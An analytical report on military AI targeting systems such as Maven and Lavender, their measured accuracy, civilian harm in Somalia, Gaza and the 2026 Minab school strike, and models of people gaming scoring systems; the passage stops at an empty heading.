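The Ukrainian figure gives a rate of false alarms, which the percentages mostly leave out. At ten wrong detections per square kilometre, a search of 500 square kilometres would produce 5,000 of them. If the area held 50 real launchers and the software found 45, fewer than 1% of its detections would be launchers, so an army that struck every detection would almost always hit the wrong thing. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each detection would need 14 hours to check them all, which could still be quicker than searching the whole area by eye.

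The 2024 figures may well be out of date. CSIS writes that, by all accounts, the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since the 2023–2024 exercises. But officials' newer figures mostly concern speed and volume. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day* reports that by November 2025, Maven's computer-vision models were detecting objects nearly five times faster than before and had made billions of detections. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on an interview with Manson, reports that language models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000.

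Accuracy matters more as targeting speeds up. A 1% error rate across 5,000 targets a day produces 50 mistakes, as many as a 5% error rate across 1,000. Manson also told GZERO Media that the process moves so quickly that people are losing the ability to cross-check the work behind a commander's decision.

### What Maven found

Maven has also had successes, some of them early. Kraus recounts that during a live American raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. At a 2020 exercise in North Carolina, the software scanned satellite images and suggested a target, which soldiers confirmed was a decommissioned tank. The system then sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven has detected Iranian missiles heading for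 Israel and rocket launchers in Yemen.

Ukraine is the best evidence that Maven's developers could repair models that failed. When Russia invaded in February 2022, the models were not suited to snow or tanks. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how the Americans gathered more satellite images and pressed technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight. They used the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv as training material. The developers also cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

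By May, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently sending Ukrainian forces the locations of possible targets, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest, according to Kraus. The Ukrainians sometimes acted on them within seconds, so they evidently found them useful. But these counts don't measure accuracy, because they don't show how many of the 267 locations held what the Americans thought they did, or how many Russian vehicles Maven missed that day.

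The platform's staff savings are easier to measure. CSIS reports that in the 2023 and 2024 exercises, about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much of that gain probably came from putting all the data on one screen. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that before such tools, analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. A system can therefore be very useful to its users even if its object recognition is mediocre.

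### Recognition aboard drones and aircraft

Analysts can check the results of software that searches satellite images, but an autonomous drone has to recognise the target itself, often with a worse view and less computing power. Manson says this kind of recognition "has not been successful" on the American drones she investigated. Developers adapted Maven's algorithms and trained them on a huge collection of images of Chinese vessels. The algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, and officials demonstrated this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2025. But the algorithms arrived late, many drones were hard to integrate with them, and some manufacturers preferred their own software.

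Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, described similar limits to Military Times. He said automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged, though he thinks it works well in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. His estimate is based on experience rather than controlled measurement, but he sells these drones and has no obvious reason to understate what they can do.

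An experimental US Air Force target-recognition tool performed poorly in 2021 when given a different kind of sensor data, Major General Daniel Simpson told the news site Defense One. The tool did well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slanting angle. On data from a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time, though its confidence score was 90%.

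A user who believed that rating would have expected ten mistakes in every 100 identifications, but the tool made 75. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The Air Force found the fault in an experiment, before any unit depended on the tool. The episode supports testing with a second sensor, since tests on the original data would not have revealed the fault.

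### Somalia after Maven arrived

If better recognition makes strikes more precise, each strike should kill fewer civilians. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, looked for this effect in Somalia, where the Pentagon introduced Maven in December 2017. The analysis, published jointly with The Intercept in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), found no evidence that AI had reduced harm. Bot Mutiny gives the numbers for the two years before and the two years after Maven's introduction.

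| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, partly because the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a rise in the rate to 0.52.

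The share of harmful strikes grew from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31). With numbers this small, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

The main confounder is a change in the rules for strikes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed those requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports a separate investigation of 884 air operations in four countries, which also linked the civilian toll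 to the rules on authorising strikes and on how much harm commanders may accept.

Special operators in Somalia disconnected Maven's first algorithms, so the period after Maven's deployment there probably includes strikes made while it was switched off. If the software played no part in many of those strikes, comparing strikes before and after deployment would understate any effect it had, good or bad.

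Shabibi's conclusion is sound if stated cautiously. The figures don't support the claim that Maven protected civilians, nor do they show that it killed more of them. Maven was meant to help the military find more targets faster, so more strikes would be expected if it worked. Researchers could learn more by comparing strikes with and without Maven under the relaxed rules, but outsiders can't do this because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

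Even the death toll is disputed. US Africa Command accepts that it has killed six civilians in Somalia, while Airwars estimates up to 170 deaths in 103 suspected incidents, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, which draws on reporting by The Guardian. Researchers who used the official count would have almost no civilian deaths with which to measure the effect of any change in targeting.

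### The strike at Barisha

In 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha in Syria. Most surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven's software correctly detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it, Shabibi writes, drawing on Manson's book.

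A survivor named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed both friends, blew off his right arm and partly disabled his left hand. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

The software correctly detected a vehicle, which would count as a success in a test of object recognition, and even as a case of the machine outperforming people. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was about who was inside and what they were doing, which a vehicle detector can't determine. The three men might have driven home unharmed if the software had missed their vehicle.

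### Lavender

In Gaza, Israel's military used a system called Lavender to identify people. A second system, the Gospel, selected buildings and other structures, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that Lavender had at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets from their apparent links to Hamas. An Israeli intelligence source said he spent 20 seconds on each target and contributed nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

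The magazine +972, which revealed Lavender in April 2024, reported that intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. The army then approved the system for wide use. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 names on the list, about 3,700 of those people had no real link to Hamas.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it didn't use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The disagreement matters because a list that is 90% right can be a reasonable starting point for an investigation but a terrible basis for killing people. A 20-second check is too short to confirm someone's role in an armed group, so if that was the only check, the final error rate would have stayed close to the list's own.

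Lavender's error rate also depended on choices the army made. The software gave each person a rating, and the army decided how high a rating had to be for someone to count as a target. One of +972's sources said the number of targets kept changing as officers moved that threshold, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police officers and civil defence workers.

In a hypothetical example, a strict threshold yields 10,000 names, of which 95% are correct, and a looser one yields 37,000, of which 90% are correct. Accuracy falls by only five percentage points, but the number of mistakes rises from 500 to 3,700, and about 12% of the added names are wrong. Engineers can report the error rate at each threshold, but commanders have to decide how many wrongly identified people they will accept in return for a longer list.

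The result of a sample check also depends on what counts as correct. Officers checked the names against other intelligence, which can be wrong in the same way as Lavender's inputs. "Linked to Hamas" is a looser standard than "a lawful target", so a name could pass the check even if the person was legally protected from attack.

### Forecasting attacks in Afghanistan

Raven Sentry is a milder example, because analysts used it to decide where to look. American and NATO intelligence officers built it in 2019 and 2020 to predict insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres in Afghanistan. As troops left, the officers expected to lose many of their informants and surveillance aircraft. Spahr (2024), who took part in the project, describes it in *Raven Sentry*.

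The team trained the model on three unclassified databases of past attacks, then set it to monitor 17 commercial sources of geographic data, along with news reports and other public information. It looked for unusual activity, such as movement along old infiltration routes or a local population behaving as if it expected trouble. The model also adjusted the risk for weather and moonlight, since past attacks had been more likely when the temperature was above 40 degrees Fahrenheit (about 4°C), the moon was less than 30% illuminated and it wasn't raining. It usually issued a warning only when several anomalies coincided.

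In October 2020, the analysts judged that Raven Sentry had reached about 70% accuracy. They were assessing their own project, and the American withdrawal ended it the following year, so there was little time for anyone else to repeat the test.

How impressive 70% is depends on how common attacks were. One of the model's warnings covered a 12-day period in Jalalabad. If attacks on a centre happen at random, once every $m$ days on average, the chance of at least one in any 12-day period is

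$$1 - e^{-12/m}.$$

If an attack occurred every ten days, 70% of warnings issued at random would come true. If one occurred every 60 days, 18% would, and a model whose warnings came true 70% of the time would be very good. Attacks large enough to threaten a government centre were presumably closer to the rarer case, but comparing the model with random guessing requires the actual frequencies.

The team used the model in a way that suited its accuracy. They tuned it like a cancer screening programme, accepting false alarms to miss fewer attacks. Analysts treated each warning as raw information and compared it with other intelligence before they sent a weekly report. A false alarm would mostly have wasted some surveillance time. But operators also used the forecasts to help position strike aircraft, where a false alarm could do more harm if the crews arrived expecting an enemy.

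### Predicting breakdowns

A 2022 audit by the US Government Accountability Office found that the armed services had made limited progress in using predictive maintenance, despite years of Pentagon policy in favour of it, and that they weren't consistently measuring the results. Predictive maintenance ought to be one of the easier military uses of AI to evaluate, since the equipment can be inspected and breakdowns are obvious.

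The accuracy of software that predicts equipment failures is hard to measure. When mechanics replace a gearbox because the software predicted it would fail, nobody learns whether it would have failed, and the prediction looks like a success in the records either way. Mechanics can check the predictions by taking the old gearbox apart to look for wear, or by leaving some suspect parts in place where a breakdown would be harmless and counting how many fail. Without such checks, a model that flags healthy parts could look excellent while wasting money on needless replacements.

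### What the figures leave out

#### The cost of each error

An accuracy figure treats every mistake as equal, but missing a launcher and striking a family's car are very different errors. Let $p$ be the probability that a detected object is a real target, $M$ the harm done by leaving a real target alone, and $F$ the harm done by striking something else. Striking does less expected harm than holding fire only if

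$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}.$$

$p$ has to exceed 50% if a wrong strike and a missed target are equally bad, and 99% if a wrong strike is 99 times worse. A single accuracy score therefore isn't enough to certify a system for every use. No formula can settle how to weigh lives in this way, and the laws of war impose their own limits.

Manson says people have told her that in a Pacific war, the American military would accept more errors at sea than in a city, if civilian ships had had time to leave. An algorithm that can tell only that some vessel is present might be good enough at sea, although it could still direct a weapon at an American ship. It would be useless in a city.

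Since the Patriot shootdowns, the US Army's manual has required crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles manually, while they typically leave ballistic and anti-radiation missiles to the automatic mode, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The computer had classified the British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so the new rule leaves that category under automatic control. Brookings also cites a proposal by the analyst Larry Lewis to make unmanned systems wait or move closer before they fire. Unmanned systems can accept the added risk of waiting because losing a drone is much less serious than losing an aircrew or killing civilians.

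Experts had advised the Pentagon to find a narrow task in which lives weren't at stake and occasional failures wouldn't be disastrous, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported. Maven began with sorting drone footage, which seemed to fit. An error rate that was tolerable for sorting footage became much more serious once the military began using the same detections for strikes.

#### The human comparison

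Analysts can't review every image themselves, even though the gap between 84% and 60% suggests that they should. In 2022, the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images its satellites collected in a single day.

If a region contains 1,000 vehicles and analysts have time to review a tenth of the imagery, they find about 84 vehicles when they detect 84% of those in that tenth. Software that detects 60% across all the imagery finds 600, along with a great many false alarms. The relevant measure is how well people and software perform together, including the time people spend clearing those false alarms, and none of the public Maven figures captures it.

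The comparison should also include human error. In 2021, an American drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who claimed that those people would have lived if the Pentagon had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. That may be right, but only if the software had noticed something in the footage and the crew had believed it. Maven spotted the shepherd in the drone video faster than the analyst had, but one clip that someone chose afterwards can't show how often it would do so. A fair test would use footage from many strikes, including ones that went as intended, and count how often the software would have stopped proper strikes as well as mistaken ones.

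#### Secrecy

Outsiders can rarely check how accurate these tools are. Project Maven has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years, and its budget is classified. Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports that the Pentagon cut its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 40 staff to nine, while a defence official claimed that Maven offered a "better layer of protection". With fewer people investigating strikes, the Pentagon itself will find fewer mistakes, and the software's record will look better than it is.

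The US military sometimes seems not to know whether AI was used in a particular strike. In February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that computer vision had helped to identify threats. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A spokesperson first told Airwars there was no indication that AI had played a part in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was among those the officer had described.

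Keeping such a record should be feasible. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's computer-vision models, uses AI so routinely that it has created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. If that label stayed attached to a target until the casualty review, investigators could at least identify which strikes to count.

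## What part did AI play in the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, a US strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American analysts had classified the site as military years earlier, and nobody corrected the target database after it became a school. Nothing published so far suggests that software mistook the school for a military target. The dispute is over whether staff would have caught the database error if they had relied less on the Maven Smart System.

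Most of what outsiders know about the planning comes from anonymous officials. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times that draws on people involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* draws on CNN's own sources. Many other outlets have summarised Bloomberg's findings, so the number of articles that blame AI is a poor guide to the amount of evidence.

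### From naval base to school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, in the same compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg's investigation found that the walls and entrances were finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

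Some American analysts noticed the changes, and one recorded them in a digital tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times after that without updating the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees it, is years behind schedule in replacing it with an automated system called MARS. Government auditors warned in 2020 of long-standing deficiencies, and in the mid-2010s some of the military's target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. The Pentagon therefore had good reason to expect that some of its records for Iran were wrong.

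The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that the planners used satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. But an image of that age would date from around 2019, after the play markings had appeared. Either the image was older than reported, or it showed the changes and nobody recognised them. If nobody recognised them, a newer image might not have helped unless someone compared it with an older one.

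### The planning and the strike

A former senior defence official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that specialised analysts designate buildings as targets years in advance, with several layers of oversight. But once a building is in the database, it may go without another review until commanders consider a strike.

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, made the Guard's navy a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, and the site was recommended as one of the targets for the first day. It is unclear from the published accounts whether people or software made that recommendation.

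In earlier wars, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how each served the operation's aims. With Maven, much of that work took minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials in the inquiry said the order for such a large attack had left less time to finalise the targets.

The military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting procedure.

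The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that the attack came on a Saturday morning, during the Iranian school week. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and when the news reached Minab, teachers phoned parents to collect their children. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was on his way. The man left for the supermarket with his son and heard the explosions ten minutes later. The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. Bloomberg's sources say two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds, but the Associated Press could not verify the number.

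### How many people died

Counts of the dead differ, partly because Iran shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites an early figure that Iranian authorities gave to the New York Times. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the later count by Minab's prosecutor.

| Who counted | Deaths | Breakdown |
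|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, March (via Human Rights Watch) | At least 175 | None given |
| Minab's prosecutor, April (via DeCamp) | 156 | 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, an unborn child, a bus driver and a clinic technician |
| Airwars (via Associated Press) | 157 to 168 | 157 identified: 123 children and 34 adults |
| Bloomberg (via Los Angeles Times) | More than 150 | At least 123 children |
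| Iranian state media (via Cohen) | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults |

The Airwars count is the most reliable, because its researchers spent months establishing who each person was. It also nearly matches the prosecutor's count. The state media figure in the last row may come from a misunderstanding, since the Associated Press reports that the same media gave 168 as the total number of dead.

### Who blames what

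Officials in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale information and inconsistencies in the intelligence about potential targets. Nobody has explained publicly why they expected that.

Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. This doesn't contradict the officials, because people can rely on software to do things its maker never promised. Two people who know Palantir's Pentagon contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

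Palantir has a commercial interest in this answer. It also has employees at Central Command's headquarters who keep the software running, so investigators could ask them what users thought Maven was checking.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. The version that Central Command used in February probably lacked them, at least in that form.

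*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blame the thousands of people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. The base was what the military calls a deliberate target, one that planners select in advance, whereas the Pentagon mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images, as well as public information about the school that Reuters found in Iranian business listings. Officials quoted by The New York Times (2026) also thought that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and suspected a common human error.

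Both articles were published in March, before Central Command received the inquiry's findings in April. Their explanation and the one from the officials who spoke to Bloomberg could both be correct. Semafor's sources explain how the record came to be wrong, while the officials' claim about over-reliance on Maven concerns why nobody caught the mistake before the attack.

Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since it can take in much more information than human analysts. An internet search or a closer look at the images could have revealed the school. But software can prevent such a mistake only if somebody uses it to check the target. Semafor's sources say that reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images, but they didn't know whether anyone had.

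Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, the language model in Maven. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Even if the earlier reports are right, there is no public evidence that Claude picked out the school or judged whether its record was current.

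President Donald Trump disputes that the United States was responsible. In June he said, "I don't think it was us", and in July he suggested that images of missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated, though he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause. The evidence of US responsibility is strong. According to a US official cited in Michigan Public (2026), a preliminary military assessment found the US at fault. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. The fragments are weaker evidence because, although they look like parts of a Tomahawk, CNN could not confirm that they came from the school, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

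The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and in a strike that killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission also said the US had not done all it could to check whether the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence", the Los Angeles Times reports. Its report is not binding, and the White House dismissed it. An attacker must verify a target whatever tools it uses, so the finding doesn't establish what part AI played.

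### Which claims have good evidence

The officials cited by Bloomberg, Semafor's sources and Palantir disagree on some points, but none of them disputes that the target record was out of date or that the government was responsible for keeping it current. Anyone can check the walls and the playground in commercial satellite images.

Unnamed officials are the source for other important claims, including the analyst's 2019 note, the excessive trust in Maven and the lack of a review by civilian-harm specialists. The officials who described the inquiry should know what it found, but they chose what to disclose, and "some personnel" could mean three people or a hundred. They may also want to protect their institutions. Senior commanders look better if their junior staff trusted the software too much than if the commanders themselves ordered a rush.

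CNN's sources blame senior commanders. They said the commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a hurry to supply targets at the start of the war.

### What kind of failure was it?

Nobody has reported that a misprediction caused the strike, such as one of Maven's image models labelling the playground a parade ground. Maven's mediocre record at recognising objects may be a serious problem elsewhere, but it doesn't explain this strike.

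If Bloomberg's officials are right, the staff at Central Command made an error of omission by failing to question an old record because the software raised no alert. In the flight simulator experiments, people missed events that the computer usually announced, but Maven may not have been able to give the kind of warning the staff seem to have waited for. They needed to know that no person or machine was checking for outdated records, and watching the screen more closely would not have helped.

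This case also illustrates how an AI system's maturity depends on the task. Maven had performed impressively in exercises at combining data and matching weapons to targets, but those results did not show that it could detect when a record was almost a decade out of date.

CNN's reporting is harder to fit into this account. The New Arab's summary of it says the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform but doesn't name Maven. If commanders overrode a correct machine warning, that was not an error of omission. It wasn't algorithm aversion either if they believed the warning but wanted to move fast.

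Both versions could be true. An old record isn't necessarily wrong, so commanders might have dismissed the warnings about age because they believed Maven would catch any record that was wrong. That is speculation, and one set of sources could also be mistaken.

Warnings about age may also have been too common to be much use. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets carried one. The school would not have stood out, and staff would have had to re-check all 600 to find the mistake. If each check took an hour, 60 analysts would have needed ten hours. A military that chooses when to start a war could do that beforehand if it had enough analysts. But Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said targeting had become a moribund career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. The Decoder reports that he told the Los Angeles Times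 there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

### Could it have happened without AI?

The strike could have happened without AI. Human Rights Watch notes that Central Command officers created the coordinates from outdated DIA data. The mistake had been in the database for years. A cruise missile can fly to fixed coordinates without Maven. Planners who drew up a much shorter list by hand might still have included Minab, because the Guard's navy was a high priority.

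But Maven may have made the strike more likely. Without it, Central Command would have needed more staff, more time or fewer targets. More staff or time would have given someone a better chance of noticing the school, and a shorter list might have left it out. The false belief that Maven was checking the data could also have discouraged people from checking it themselves.

Commanders could have used the hours that Maven saved to compare old and new images of every target. But the administration wanted a huge attack at once, so commanders used the time to hit more targets instead. The people who set that pace are responsible for it, though they could hardly have demanded it without tools like Maven.

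Better use of technology might also have prevented the strike. One of CNN's sources said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but that the findings never reached the database. The Pentagon already had the information it needed. More AI would have helped only if it could have read the system where that information was stored, or found the school from public sources.

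### The cuts to civilian-harm staff

After the 2021 Kabul drone strike, the Biden administration built up teams to reduce civilian harm. They map where civilians live and work, estimate who is likely to be present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut staff across several of these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

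No member of that team reviewed the Minab site. Officials in the inquiry attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews were never required, but they had become routine. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

One person had no realistic chance of reviewing 1,000 targets. The full team of ten would have had 100 targets each and could have given each one only a brief look, unless the team had joined the planning early. A brief look might have been enough, given how visible the playground was.

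The cuts also affected the no-strike list, which records schools, hospitals, mosques and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 2024, told the Associated Press that its work on updating the list stopped when Hegseth reduced its staff. If the school had been on the list, planners could have caught the mistake without a special review of the site. But Bryant also said people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date when he worked there. The cuts therefore stopped an update that had been needed for years, and nobody knows whether it would have reached the Minab school before the strike.

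The cuts and the reliance on Maven may have jointly caused the strike. Suppose an unhurried review of the images would have caught the mistake 60% of the time, and a separate civilian-harm review 50% of the time. With both in place, the mistake would get through 20% of the time. If haste and trust in the software reduced the first figure to 20%, and nobody did the second review, it would get through 80% of the time. Restoring either safeguard would halve that to 40%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why evidence that one safeguard failed doesn't clear the people who weakened the other.

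### The unreleased inquiry

The Pentagon had not released its report by mid-October 2026, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months. Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that it would stay unpublished at least until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on.

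Another source of evidence is missing. After a notable strike, the DIA almost always reviews all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, but Cohen reports that by early July nobody had ordered this review for Minab. A US official told CNN that the Pentagon's inquiry was meant to replace it, while another CNN source said the two could have run at the same time.

The full report could answer several open questions, such as which system produced the warnings about old data, who overrode them, and whether Maven or a person recommended the site for the first day. Members of Congress have tried to force its release. *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (Stassis, 2026) reports that senators added a provision to the annual defence bill that would restrict Hegseth's travel spending until the department hands over information. The House committee's version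 would give the Pentagon 30 days to submit the report once it is complete. Congress had not agreed on a final bill as of 17 November (The Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). Even if the House provision becomes law, the 30 days won't begin while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is unfinished.

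## How do people game a system that scores them?

A soldier who wants a posting and knows that software will score him can change how he moves his eyes, what he says into a microphone or how he fills in a form. Verbruggen worried about this because judging a soldier's performance is subjective and depends on context, which AI handles badly. Soldiers might adapt to a measure that was inadequate from the start. Computer scientists have a simple model of this behaviour that predicts who will game a score and who will be worse off as a result.

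### The basic model

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model of this kind of gaming, beginning with an example from school admissions. Studies have found that the number of books in a family's home is highly correlated with a child's success at school, so a school could use it to choose students. But parents who learn about the rule can buy books that nobody reads. The child is no better at schoolwork, and the number of books is no longer a useful guide.

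The model is a game with two moves. First, an institution publishes a rule $f$. The rule takes a person's features $x$, meaning whatever the institution measures about him, and gives 1 if it accepts him and 0 if it rejects him. He then chooses new features $x'$ to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$b \times f(x') - c(x, x').$$

Here $b$ is what acceptance is worth to him, and $c(x, x')$ is the money, effort or risk involved in moving from $x$ to $x'$, which is zero if he stays at $x$. He therefore changes his features only if the institution would otherwise reject him and he can get accepted by moving to some $x'$ for which $c(x, x')$ is no more than $b$. The institution tries to judge what he was like before any change, and it chooses $f$ knowing how he will respond.

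Suppose an army scores 500 soldiers on a headset exercise. If they were all honest, ten would get each score from 50 to 99. Soldiers whose honest score is 70 or more are qualified for a popular posting. The posting is worth 10 units to each soldier, and faking each extra point takes 1 unit of effort.

If the army requires a score of 70 for a posting, a soldier who would honestly score 65 can give up 5 units to fake the missing points and get a posting worth 10. A soldier at 59 would have to give up 11, so he doesn't fake. A soldier at 60 breaks even, and the example assumes that he fakes. Everyone who would honestly score 60 or more therefore reaches 70, so 400 soldiers get the posting and a quarter of them aren't qualified.

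### Who pays when the bar goes up

The army could raise the passing score to 80. Soldiers will still fake up to ten points, so everyone who honestly scores 70 or more will reach 80, and nobody else will find it worthwhile to fake enough points to pass. The army then selects exactly the right 300 soldiers, but those who honestly score between 70 and 79 now have to fake points to pass. A soldier who honestly scores 70 loses 10 units by faking, which is all the posting is worth to him.

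*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls this cost to honest people the social burden and defines it as the average cost that qualified people would have to incur to be accepted, whether or not they choose to incur it.

| Bar | Qualified soldiers who pass | Unqualified soldiers who pass | Social burden (units per qualified soldier) |
|---|---|---|---|
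| 70 | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| 75 | 300 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 80 | 300 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 85 | 250 | 0 | 4.0 |

Soldiers spend 550 units on faking when the bar is 70 and the same amount when it is 80. Unqualified soldiers do all of the faking at 70 and qualified soldiers do all of it at 80.

Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off holds for a broad class of cost functions. Any rule that is more accurate than the one that would be best if nobody gamed it also puts a greater burden on qualified people. They suggest that institutions should often choose a bar between the two extremes, which here are 70 and 80. A bar of 85 is worse than 80 for both the army and the soldiers.

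The burden can also fall unequally. Suppose half the soldiers at each score can practise with the headset, so each fake point takes them 0.5 units of effort, while it takes the others 2. With the bar at 80, soldiers with access can add 20 points and pass with a true score of 60 or more, while those without it can add only five and need at least 75. The army then accepts 50 unqualified soldiers who had access and rejects 25 qualified ones who didn't. No single bar is right for both groups. Milli and colleagues found that making a rule more robust to gaming can widen such gaps, and illustrated the problem with American credit-score data.

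Raising the passing threshold is easy when there is only one score, but real software combines many measurements, and soldiers can change some more easily than others. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to compute nearly optimal rules for some kinds of expense or effort involved in gaming, such as buying extra books. For the general case, they proved that even a good approximation to the best rule is computationally hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that there is probably no fast general method even for finding a rule that small adjustments can't improve.

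### Gaming and real improvement

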